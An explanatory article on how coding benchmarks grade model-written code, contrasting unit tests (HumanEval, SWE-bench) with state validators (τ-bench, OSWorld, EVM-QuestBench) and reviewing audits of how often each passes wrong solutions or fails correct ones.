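# Grading model-written code by its effects: state validators compared with unit tests

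## Two ways to grade code by running it

A benchmark for a code-writing language model consists of a set of tasks and a grader, a program that decides whether the model's attempt at a task succeeded. The reported score is usually the share of attempts that passed. Most graders now run the code, but they differ in what they check afterwards. Some call a piece of the code with chosen inputs and compare the result with an expected one. Programmers call this check a unit test, though the term also covers the larger test suites of coding benchmarks. Other graders let the code act on a copy of a real environment, such as a database, a desktop computer or a blockchain, and then inspect that copy. These are state validators, or validators for short, though many papers call them "verifiers" or "evaluators".

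Developers use these verdicts for leaderboards and as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Abrich points out in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) that a lenient grader therefore rewards mistakes.

Until about 2021, researchers mostly graded generated code without running it, by comparing its text with a reference solution, the benchmark's own correct answer. The usual metric, BLEU, came from machine translation. It counts the short runs of words that two texts share and penalizes answers that are too short. *CodeBLEU* (2020) added comparisons of syntax and data flow. Similarity to the reference is a poor test of correctness because a task has a vast number of correct programs, most of which look little like the reference, and a broken program can differ from it by one missing colon. *Evaluating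 Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs for the same problem and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily. For *Out of the BLEU* (2022), Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues had developers rate Python one-liners. They found that none of six text metrics could reliably show which of two models was better when their scores lay within five points of each other on a 100-point scale. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.92 between average CodeBLEU scores and the rate at which solutions pass their tests, but the scores of individual right and wrong solutions overlapped there too. Running the code is a much better way to judge an individual solution, though somebody has to write the checks.

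### A sort and a payment

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. The grader calls the function with [3, 1, 2] and checks that it returns [1, 2, 3]. A few more lists, including an empty one and one with repeats, are mostly enough to grade the function, because the task concerns only the return value. A function that sorted correctly but also deleted a file would pass. Chen and colleagues ran their models' programs in a sandbox, but they built it to protect the host machine and the network, and they still graded the programs with unit tests.

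Now suppose the task is to write a script that pays Ben 20 dollars from Ana's account. The return value is almost useless as evidence, since a script can print "paid" without transferring the money, so the grader has to read the ledger. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps), which can write that it cancelled a booking when only the database shows whether it did.

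Say that Ana has 100 dollars, Ben has 5, and Carol, who is not involved in the payment, has 40. These balances and everything else in the ledger are the *starting state*. The *final state* is the same stored data after the attempt. If the script worked, Ana has 80, Ben has 25, Carol still has 40, and the ledger contains one new payment record. The *state difference* is the list of records that the attempt added, deleted or modified. In a successful run, it contains two modified balances and one added payment record. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) computes the difference by copying every table before and after the run and matching records by their identifiers. A record found only in the second copy counts as added, one found only in the first counts as deleted, and one whose contents differ between the copies counts as modified.

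A correct attempt has to satisfy two requirements. The *postcondition* is what the task requires to be true in the final state. Here, Ben must be 20 dollars richer, and the money must have come from Ana. The *frame condition* is that everything the task did not ask to change stays as it was, so Carol keeps her 40 dollars and Ben keeps his postal address. A change that breaks the frame condition is a *side effect*. The terms "postcondition" and "frame condition" come from older work on specifying programs, where the difficulty of saying exactly what must stay unchanged is called the frame problem.

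The boundary between the two can depend on how someone writes the check. Suppose the script pays Ben twice. A check that Ben has exactly 25 dollars fails because he has 45. A check that the ledger contains a 20-dollar payment from Ana to Ben passes, so only a check on the rest of the ledger can catch the extra payment. Abrich counts extra copies of a requested record as violations of the frame condition, which seems the more useful convention, since the requested payment did happen.

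### What the check reads

It is tempting to say that some benchmarks have tests and others have validators. That gets the distinction wrong, because people often write validators in an ordinary test framework. These two lines could sit in the same Python file:

```python
assert sort_list([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
assert ledger.balance("Ben") == 25
```

The first line calls the model's code and checks what it returns. The second runs after the script has finished and reads the resulting state of the ledger, without calling the model's code. Published labels don't show which of these methods a benchmark uses. Pysklo and colleagues sort well-known benchmarks by how they evaluate, and they list both SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench under "tests". Zhang and colleagues list what each grader receives as input, which is the patched code repository for SWE-bench and the final filesystem for Terminal-Bench.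 Both classifications are accurate, but only the list of inputs shows what kind of mistake each grader could detect.

HumanEval, released by Chen and colleagues, judges code purely by return values. It has 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. SWE-bench has a model repair a real open-source project and then runs the project's tests on it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that these include tests of existing behaviour that the repair should not have broken, which come close to a frame condition for code. The patched repository is a kind of final state, but the tests mostly judge it by calling its code, so SWE-bench belongs with the unit tests. Terminal-Bench, where an agent works at the command line of an isolated machine, is closer to the middle between unit tests and state validators. Its tests inspect the files the agent leaves behind,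 and if one of those files is a program, a test can run it.

The remaining benchmarks use state validators in the full sense. AppWorld has agents write code that uses nine simulated everyday apps and, according to *ProST* (2025), checks the final database against hand-written assertions. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has an agent handle customer-service requests and requires the final database to be identical to a single goal database. It also requires certain facts, such as a refund amount, to appear in the agent's replies, so the grader does check some output. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a desktop in a virtual machine and has a script for each task that extracts the relevant files or application data, for instance to check whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. In forked-chain benchmarks such as *EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and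 colleagues, 2026), the script sends payments and trades on a fork, a private copy of a live blockchain's state, and a validator checks the effect on balances and permissions.

State validators also can't detect whether the agent skipped a required step if that step leaves no record in the final state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass τ-bench after issuing a return without the customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

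### Some blockchain vocabulary

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can rewrite it. The benchmarks use Ethereum or chains that work like it. The documentation page *Ethereum accounts* defines an *account* as an entity that has a balance of ether, the chain's own currency, and can send messages. Whoever holds an account's private key, a secret number that works as a password, controls the account. Some accounts, called *smart contracts*, have no key and are controlled by a program instead. Anyone can put a smart contract on the chain, and its program runs when another account calls it.

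A *transaction* is an instruction that an account signs and sends, and it is the only way to change anything on the chain (Snake Charmers, *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2*). To pay Ben in something other than ether, Ana uses a *token*, which is a smart contract that keeps a table of who owns how much. Most tokens offer the same set of functions, defined in *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), so a wallet or an exchange can handle any of them with the same code. To pay Ben 20 tokens, Ana calls the contract's transfer function, which subtracts 20 from her balance in the table and adds 20 to his. The chain also charges a fee that slightly lowers Ana's ether balance, and any sensible frame condition has to allow for that.

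Token contracts store only whole numbers, so they count in a *smallest unit*. The token's *decimals* setting gives the number of decimal places between that unit and one token. Ether's smallest unit is the wei, and 10¹⁸ wei make one ether. Most tokens also use 18 decimals, but *Understand the ERC-20 token smart contract* warns developers to watch for exceptions. With 6 decimals, 20 tokens are 20,000,000 units, and a script that assumes 18 decimals would attempt a transfer a trillion times too large.

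That attempt would almost certainly *revert*, meaning the transaction would fail and the chain would undo every change it had made except the fee. If a script makes the opposite mistake and assumes 6 decimals for an 18-decimal token, it sends Ben a trillionth of what he should get, and nothing stops it. The chain issues a *receipt* for every transaction it processes, recording whether the transaction succeeded or reverted, and the receipt for Ben's tiny payment is marked as a success. The token standard also lets a transfer function report failure by returning "false" instead of reverting, so a receipt can be marked as a success even when no tokens moved. A grader that checks only the receipt will pass both the underpayment and the failed transfer.

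The last term is *approval*, which is permission for another account, usually a smart contract, to take up to a stated amount of an account's tokens. Exchanges on the chain depend on approvals, so trading one token for another often takes two transactions, an approval and then the trade. An approval transfers no tokens, so a validator that checks only balances won't detect one that the script left in place for far more tokens than it needed.

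### One table, several error rates

A *false positive* is a pass that the grader gives to an attempt that did not do the task correctly. A *false negative* is a fail that it gives to an attempt that did. Here is an invented grader that has judged 100 attempts, of which 60 were in fact correct:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt is correct | 57 | 3 (false negatives) | 60 |
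| Attempt is incorrect | 8 (false positives) | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of incorrect attempts that pass, or 8 of 40 (20%). The share of passes that are wrong is 8 of 65 (about 12%), and the share of fails that are wrong is 3 of 35 (about 9%). All of these appear in published audits, sometimes under confusing names, and converting one into another requires the rest of the table.

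The mix of attempts matters a great deal. Give the same grader 100 attempts by a weaker model that gets only 20 right, and let it err as before, failing 5% of correct attempts and passing 20% of incorrect ones. It now passes 19 correct attempts and 16 incorrect ones. The false positive rate is still 20%, but 16 of 35 passes are wrong, which is 46%. In general, if $c$ is the share of attempts that are correct, $f$ the false positive rate and $m$ the share of correct attempts that fail, then

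$$\text{share of passes that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + (1-m)c}.$$

The denominator is the benchmark's reported score. In the example, the stronger model scores 65 when it should score 60, and the weaker one scores 35 when it should score 20. The grader inflates the weaker model's score more, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 30.

With real graders the choice of rate can be just as consequential. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, audited six graders for GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. In their main collection one grader, KernelGYM, passed 329 candidates on which the audit reached a decision, and the audit judged 233 of them wrong, or 70.8% of passes. The audit found 268 wrong candidates in all, so the same 233 give a false positive rate of 86.9%. Li and colleagues use the name "false-accept rate" for the 70.8% figure, and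 a reader who took it for the false positive rate would be off by 16 points. (Both numbers also rest on a strict reading of which library code a kernel may call. Human reviewers with a more permissive rubric put the share of wrong passes nearer 52%.)

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts, all recorded as failures by five benchmarks, and concluded that 15.3% of these fail verdicts were wrong. Seven of the 23 wrong verdicts came from broken tasks, such as a question about battery charge on a machine without a battery. That leaves 16 false negatives in the sense above, or 10.7% of the 150 attempts. Because the sample contained no passes, it cannot be used to calculate a false positive rate, as the paper acknowledges. It also cannot be used to calculate the share of correct attempts that the graders failed.

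Auditors can also create attempts that they already know to be correct or incorrect. *TerminalWorld* (2026) ran two attempts at each of its 1,530 command-line tasks: the reference solution, which had to pass every test, and an attempt that did nothing, which had to fail them all. This check takes little effort but catches only crude errors in the grader. Abrich plants a single mistake in the reference solution, which can expose much subtler gaps. But because the auditor chose the mistakes, the proportion the grader misses can't be used to estimate how often it passes the mistakes that agents make on their own.

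## How a test suite grades a patch, and how often it is wrong

HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems, shows the method at its simplest.

### Grading a single function

Each HumanEval prompt contains the first lines of a function, with its name, arguments and a description of what it should do, often with an example. One such function, `incr_list`, should return a list with every element increased by 1, so [1, 2, 3] should give [2, 3, 4]. The model writes the rest of the function, and Chen and colleagues stop it as soon as it starts something new, such as a second function. The grader then runs the finished function against hidden assertions of the form `assert incr_list([5, 2]) == [6, 3]`, and the attempt fails if any assertion is false.

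A model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different program each time. Chen and colleagues therefore draw many samples per problem and report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples passes. They generate $n$ samples (200 in their experiments), count the $c$ samples that pass, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

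The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ samples that contain no passing sample, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the problems. If one of four samples passes, there are six ways to pick two. Three of those pairs leave out the passing sample, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Calculating pass@2 directly from the pass rate, here 1/4, as 1 − (1 − 1/4)² ≈ 0.44 underestimates it on average. Suppose a model passes a problem exactly half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and we draw two samples. This shortcut gives 0 if both fail, 0.75 if one passes and 1 if both pass, which averages 0.625 over many repetitions. The formula gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same cases, which averages 0.75.

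Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The higher rate is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 100 programs is right. A fine-tuned version solved 44.5% of the problems when its own confidence was used to choose the program, and 77.5% when the tests were used.

A large $k$ also magnifies the grader's false positives. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but 2% of its wrong programs pass the tests. If the samples are independent, its pass@100 on that problem is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

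### Grading a patch to a real project

The original SWE-bench (2023) has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users of these projects report bugs or ask for features in *issues*. A developer responds with a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that often includes new tests along with the fix. SWE-bench uses the fix as the reference solution, which most papers call the "gold patch", and the tests as the grader.

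The builders run those tests on the project with and without the fix and keep two lists. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, so they check whether the repair worked. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both times, so they check whether a patch has broken something that used to work. Grading then goes like this:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the tests nor the reference solution.
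2. It produces a *patch*, a list of lines to add and remove.
3. The grading program starts a container, an isolated environment with its own files and libraries, that holds the old version of the project.
4. It applies the model's patch and the pull request's changes to the tests.
5. It runs the tests. The attempt passes only if every test on both lists passes.

Tests are run in containers so that differences between machines don't change the results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that some of the original tests could fail just because the machine ran a different operating system or Python version.

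*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a problem with step 5. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. A large project has many other test files, and a patch can break something that only those files test.

SWE-bench now has two well-known successors. For SWE-bench Verified (2024), OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers per task, and kept 500. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. But *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that the review never measured whether the tests accepted wrong patches. SWE-bench Pro (2025) has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Its changes are larger, averaging 107 lines across four files according to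 *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), and people have added written requirements to the issues.

### What the tests take for granted

To test a piece of code, one needs a name to call, an input to call it with, and the right answer for that input. HumanEval supplies the name in the prompt, and a small function with a clear description doesn't need many inputs. Tests can be very reliable under these conditions. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), researchers took 216 repaired programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and submitted them to the practice site LeetCode, which has fuller hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. (The paper calls this a false-positive rate. In the terms used here it is the share of passes that are wrong, and it leaves out repairs identical to the known answer.)

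A GitHub issue describes a problem to people who know the project, and it may not specify the function to call, the inputs to test or the answers to expect. The developer who fixed the issue chose the inputs they thought worth checking, and the expected answers are whatever that developer's fix produces, including details nobody else would have guessed.

Wrong code can pass when the tests try too few inputs. *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's `escape()` function replaces certain characters in a text with codes, and `urlize()` has to reverse those codes before it can process web addresses. The issue called for a different output format from `escape()`, so the reference solution changes both functions. An agent called Trae changed only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still looked for the old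 format. Trae's patch passed because the tests called only `escape()`.

When the expected answer is too particular, correct code fails. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a SWE-bench Pro task about writing out the entries of a table of contents, which The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces to the OpenLibrary project. The prompt specifies the format down to the spacing, with examples. The hidden test wants one more space:

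```text
Example in the prompt:   " | Chapter 1 | 1"
Hidden test:             "  | Chapter 1 | 1"
```

A model that follows the prompt exactly gets a fail.

Both mistakes arise because the developer wrote the tests to confirm that a fix they already had worked. Tests written for that purpose don't have to catch every way another fix could be wrong, or accept every different fix that is also right.

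### Finding the holes with coverage and mutation

Adding tests is the obvious way to improve a suite that checks too little. EvalPlus (2023) added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval and a similar benchmark, and pass rates fell by 15–20%. SWE-Bench+ (2024) used a slower method, having people inspect patches that had passed. More recent papers use two main methods to find where a suite is weak before adding tests to it.

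*Coverage* is the share of the code that runs during the tests. A bug in a line that never runs can't make a test fail. Yu and colleagues' tool, SWE-ABS, identifies the lines that the reference solution changed, along with the lines in the same function or class that feed values into them or use values from them. It then has a language model write tests for any of these lines that the existing suite doesn't run.

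A test can run a line without checking its result, however. The tool finds such gaps by *mutation*: it puts a deliberate mistake into the reference solution and runs the existing tests. If they still pass, the altered version has survived, which means the suite doesn't catch that mistake. A language model then writes a test that the reference solution passes and the survivor fails.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a file reader in the astronomy library Astropy, which should treat the word "NO" as missing data regardless of capitalization. The reference solution converts the word to capitals before comparing it. The mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", and it passes the existing tests because they contain only those two spellings. A test with "No" catches it. Abrich applies the same idea to state validators by planting mistakes.

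The mutation step mattered more than the coverage step. Before either step, tests that a language model wrote from the issue, the fix and the existing tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 of the 500 Verified tasks. The coverage step raised that number to 198, and the mutation step raised it to 251.

Li, Xu and colleagues built a similar tool, STING, which produces mutants by applying 32 fixed operations, such as swapping "equal" for "not equal" or skipping a loop, and by asking a language model for plausible mistakes. At least one mutant survived on 385 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 77%. The language model produced a surviving mutant on nearly all of those tasks, while the fixed operations produced one on only 50.

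That 77% describes the test suites, not the error rate for graded attempts, since agents may rarely make the mistakes that survived. It may also be too high, because some survivors may behave exactly like the reference solution despite the filters meant to remove them. The firmer figure is 211 tasks (42%). For each of these, STING produced a test that the reference solution passes and a survivor fails. These tests also passed STING's checks for unfairness.

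In a sample of 77 tasks where wrong patches passed the tests, 43 had tests with too few kinds of input, 15 had tests that skipped one of the code paths the fix had changed, and 13 had tests that ran the right code but checked too little of the result. The tests for the remaining six didn't cover differences in the environment, for example because they always started from a clean setup.

### How many passing patches are wrong

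Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests by the end of 2025, all from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it from first place to fifth, and all 30 agents changed rank.

If all of those rejections are right, 19.78% of the passes are wrong. The false positive rate, which is the share of incorrect patches that pass, is higher. Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. If those failures were all deserved too, there were 6,143 incorrect attempts, of which 2,184, or 36%, passed the original tests. The rate would be higher if some of the failed patches were correct, and lower if the new tests rejected some correct patches.

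Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Seven patches confused one type of data with another, six mishandled boundary cases such as empty input, one had an off-by-one error, and four fitted no category. One logic error involved Django's button for saving a record as a new one. The button should appear for users with permission to add records, but the agent's patch also required permission to change them. Yu and colleagues' slides for the ICML conference give a different split: 46 logic errors, 29 incomplete fixes, 13 type errors and 12 boundary errors. The slides report agreement of 0.67 between the sorters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the counts for the smaller categories shouldn't be given much weight. In both versions, faulty logic and incomplete fixes account for at least three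 quarters of the sample.

Some of the rejections are strict enough to be debatable. Twenty-five patches lost their pass because they handed a database password to another program without first converting it to text. This is a real bug, but it matters only if someone has set a password that isn't text, such as a number, and the issue as Yu and colleagues summarize it asks only for a change in how Django passes the password on.

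STING gives a second opinion on many of the same patches. Its tests rejected 329 patches from the top ten agents and lowered their scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points. The ten agents had about 3,850 passes between them, so STING rejected some 8.5% of passes, less than half of the share that SWE-ABS rejected. The difference isn't due to the choice of agents. These five appear in both studies with the same original score:

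| Agent | Passes on the original tests | Rejected by SWE-ABS | Rejected by STING |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 394 | 83 | 32 |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 387 | 60 | 30 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 384 | 78 | 40 |
| EPAM AI/Run + Claude 4 Sonnet | 384 | 65 | 37 |
| ACoder | 382 | 73 | 37 |

TRAE still leads these five when the patches STING rejects are removed, but removing those SWE-ABS rejects puts live-SWE-agent first and TRAE third. SWE-ABS either finds many wrong patches that STING misses or rejects more acceptable patches, and probably does both. Li, Xu and colleagues inspected 66 of STING's rejections and found them sound apart from one ambiguous case, but nobody seems to have checked the patches on which the two tools disagree.

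A study by Wang, Pradel and Liu helps explain why two careful attempts can differ so much. They took the 877 patches from three older agents that had passed Verified, and first ran all of each project's tests instead of only the test files that the pull request had changed. This step alone showed that 7.8% of the patches were wrong. One patch changed how Django encodes session data in an old format, so Django's existing decoder could no longer read the result. SWE-bench missed the error because it never runs the file that contains the decoder's test.

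They then had a language model write tests that would pass on the reference solution and fail on the agent's patch, or the other way round. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. These patches demonstrably behave differently from the reference solution, but they can still be correct. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore misread the figure when they cite it as the share of passing patches that are incorrect. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. For the other 51, neither the issue nor the project established the right behaviour.

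From this they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are incorrect, which inflates the agents' scores by about 6 points. The estimate counts every undecidable patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The strengthened suites have to come down on one side in such cases, and since their tests must pass on the reference solution, they will tend to side with it. That may well account for part of the gap between 11% and 19.78%, although the two studies also looked at different agents. (Project maintainers can apply a different standard again, namely whether they would merge the patch, which is what METR (2026) studied.)

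More recently, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. It counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models agreed that it was wrong and a script showed it behaving differently from both the old code and the reference solution. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 26.1% were wrong by this rule. The true share could be higher, because the rule misses patches that break nothing but leave the repair unfinished. It could also be lower, because two of the researchers each checked 15 of the patches judged wrong and agreed with the verdict on only 10 and 12 of them. The patches also came from a small model with 9 billion parameters, and a weaker model tends to have a larger share of wrong patches among those that pass, even if the grader is no worse.

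For the leading agents of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, roughly one pass in ten was wrong on a cautious reading and one in five on a strict one. Newer benchmarks with purpose-written tests have the same problem. DeepSWE, which the analytics firm Artificial Analysis adopted in place of SWE-bench Pro, has hand-written checks. In their *Veritas* audit, Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from its reference solutions, and on 36 of 106 tasks an incomplete solution still got full marks. Like STING's 77%, that figure is a share of tasks whose tests have gaps.

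### When the stricter suite is too strict

The new tests have the same weakness as the old ones because the model that writes them can see the reference solution. Yu and colleagues' tool looks for tests tied to one particular fix and loosens them, but when the researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand, they found that 53 still had such tests.

One of the 53 concerns pytest, a program for running Python tests, which crashed when it tried to display certain values. The reference solution displays them safely and cuts them off at 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention a length, and the function the fix uses has a default limit of 240. But one of the generated tests required at most 42 characters, so it would have rejected a good repair that kept the default.

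Yu and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, which is the share of tasks (53) for which the tool first wrote an unfair test. They don't measure the share of correct patches that the strengthened suite rejects. They corrected the tests for those 53 tasks by hand before calculating their main results. Excluding these tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, so almost a quarter of all rejections come from tasks whose tests needed manual correction. Without that correction, the headline figure would include patches rejected because of unfair tests.

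STING tries to automate the check. It rewrites the reference solution without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and throws out any new test that fails on the rewritten version. A language model then screens the remaining tests. Together these filters removed 302 of 1,316 candidate tests, or 23%.

The rewriting step catches tests that depend on how the code looks, but not tests that require one behaviour where several would be correct. A renamed and rearranged copy of the pytest fix would still cut values off at 42 characters, so the unfair test would still pass on it. Only the language model's screening could exclude such a test. Measuring how many correct patches a suite rejects requires correct patches that behave differently from the reference solution. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) takes a similar approach, using pools of correct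 and incorrect patches for 619 tasks. A suite gets credit for a task only if it reproduces the original problem, rejects every incorrect patch and accepts every correct one.

### How many correct patches fail

The original tests were already rejecting correct patches before anyone strengthened them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified problems, each reviewed by at least six software engineers, and reported material flaws in 59.4% of them.

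The largest group, 35.5% of the 138, had tests that only one implementation could pass. For example, an issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was a request for diagrams to show the types that programmers declare. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer wrote for this change and which isn't mentioned in the issue. A patch without a function of that name fails before any test runs. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior not described in the issue. In one case, from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover all three issues that the pull request fixed, but the prompt describes only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

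The 59.4% is a share of 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. An unfair test can make a capable model fail repeatedly, so choosing tasks by failure favors those with unfair tests. The figure doesn't directly measure the other 362 problems, and it can't be converted into a false negative rate for attempts. It does give a minimum share for the whole benchmark, since 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

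GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the prompt doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and their code and release notes end up in training data. A test that rejects every fix except the original therefore favours models that have memorised it.

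Zhang, Xu and colleagues show how strong the selection effect can be. Their audit of SWE-Gym also looked for false negatives. Whenever either of two language models flagged a test as possibly requiring something the issue hadn't specified, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. On 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a fix that at least one of the models judged reasonable. In a sample of 512 tasks, such a test was present in 74% of the tasks that the small model never solved in eight tries, and in 20% of those it sometimes solved.

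These verdicts rest on language models' views of what is reasonable, so they need checking. Without knowing the verdicts, two of the researchers examined 45 of the suspect assertions and agreed that 33 required something that neither the issue nor the project determined. Repairing the issues gave stronger evidence. When the team added the missing requirement to the issue, the small model passed about two more of its eight attempts on average. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its passes from zero to seven.

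The errors also affected training. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on held-out Verified problems, and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, than models trained on the same number of unaudited tasks of similar difficulty. Adding tests to catch false positives made no further detectable difference, but those tests caught only about a quarter of the known false positives, so this is weak evidence that false positives are harmless in training.

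When OpenAI gave up on Verified in February, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew that advice later in the year after a second audit. In that audit, an automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts on all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249, or 34.1%. From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate is a share of the whole public benchmark, although nobody further investigated the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

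Most categories of "broken" task here involve correct patches that fail because the tests are too strict or because the prompt omits requirements or misleads. The exception is low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found such tests in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the human reviewers named them as the main problem in 9.4%.

Both numbers look small next to what SWE-ABS found on the same benchmark. Yu and colleagues took 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, and their new tests rejected at least one passing patch on 97 of them, or 64.7%. The two results aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a task was broken, which is a stricter criterion than whether its tests miss something, and a filter that relies partly on records of failed attempts will tend to find tests that are too strict. Some of the 97 may also involve unfair new tests,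 since Yu and colleagues describe their hand check only for Verified. But a difference this large also suggests that missing tests are hard to spot by reading. A reviewer can see that a test requires two spaces where the prompt shows one, but has to know that `urlize()` depends on the changed code to notice that no test calls it.

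## How a state validator grades a script on a forked blockchain

Unlike SWE-bench's tests, a state validator doesn't depend on the names used in a script. But someone still has to decide in advance which balances and permissions a correct script would change, by how much, and how large an error to allow.

EVM-QuestBench is a good benchmark for studying those decisions because Yang and colleagues published its task definitions as well as a paper. The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) runs smart contracts on Ethereum and compatible chains. The benchmark uses a compatible chain, BNB Smart Chain, whose currency is BNB. Of its 107 tasks, 62 are what the paper calls atomic, meaning the script has to do a single thing, such as make a payment, grant an approval or trade one token for another. The other 45 are composite tasks, which are workflows of two to six steps, most often three. In a typical workflow,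 the script deposits two tokens in a pool that other people trade against (adding liquidity), then locks the receipt for that deposit in another contract to earn rewards (staking).

### From an instruction to a transaction

Each task has two to five wordings of the same instruction, such as "Transfer {percentage}% of my BNB balance to {to_address}". The runner, the program that conducts the evaluation, picks one at random and fills in the placeholders. For a plain BNB payment, it draws a random recipient and an amount between 0.001 and 0.1 BNB. For a percentage payment, it draws a multiple of five from 10 to 90. The validator receives the same values, so it can check for the result this run should have produced.

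Random values make a memorised answer much less useful. GPT-5.2 could solve a SWE-bench task by recalling a parameter from Django's history, but a script with a memorised amount and recipient would almost always fail here. But the tasks are public and otherwise fixed, so a model trained on them could still learn which contract and function each one needs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk on the dataset's page and ask users to report any known exposure in training.

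A vague instruction would make a validator unfair, much as an incomplete GitHub issue makes a test suite unfair. Yang and colleagues therefore had three language models rate the clarity of all 373 wordings. By average rating, 336 fell in the "precise" band, 37 in "moderate" and none in "vague".

Along with the instruction, the model gets the address of the account it is acting for and a list of contract addresses. In a single-action task it has one chance to write a module in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. For the instruction "Transfer 15% of my BNB balance", a correct module looks roughly like this, with the recipient's address shortened:

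```typescript
export async function executeSkill(providerUrl, agentAddress, deployedContracts) {
  const provider = new ethers.JsonRpcProvider(providerUrl);
  const balance = await provider.getBalance(agentAddress);
  return { to: "0xA1b2...C3d4", value: balance * 15n / 100n };
}
```

The module reads the balance and returns a *transaction request*, which describes a transaction but doesn't send it. The `to` field holds the recipient and `value` holds the amount of BNB. When the recipient is a smart contract, a third field holds the *calldata*, a string of bytes that specifies which function to call and with what arguments. The runner signs the request and submits it to the fork. It generates a new private key for each run and keeps the key hidden from the model. Before every task, it resets the fork to the same snapshot so that one task can't affect the next.

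This arrangement limits the damage a script can do. A single-action script returns exactly one transaction, so it can't pay Ben twice in separate transactions. But the arrangement also limits what the benchmark can test. Some tokens have a `permit` function, which accepts an approval that the owner has signed without sending a transaction. EVM-QuestBench has a task named after this function and labels it "hard", but the instruction is to make an ordinary approval, perhaps because the model has no key to sign with.

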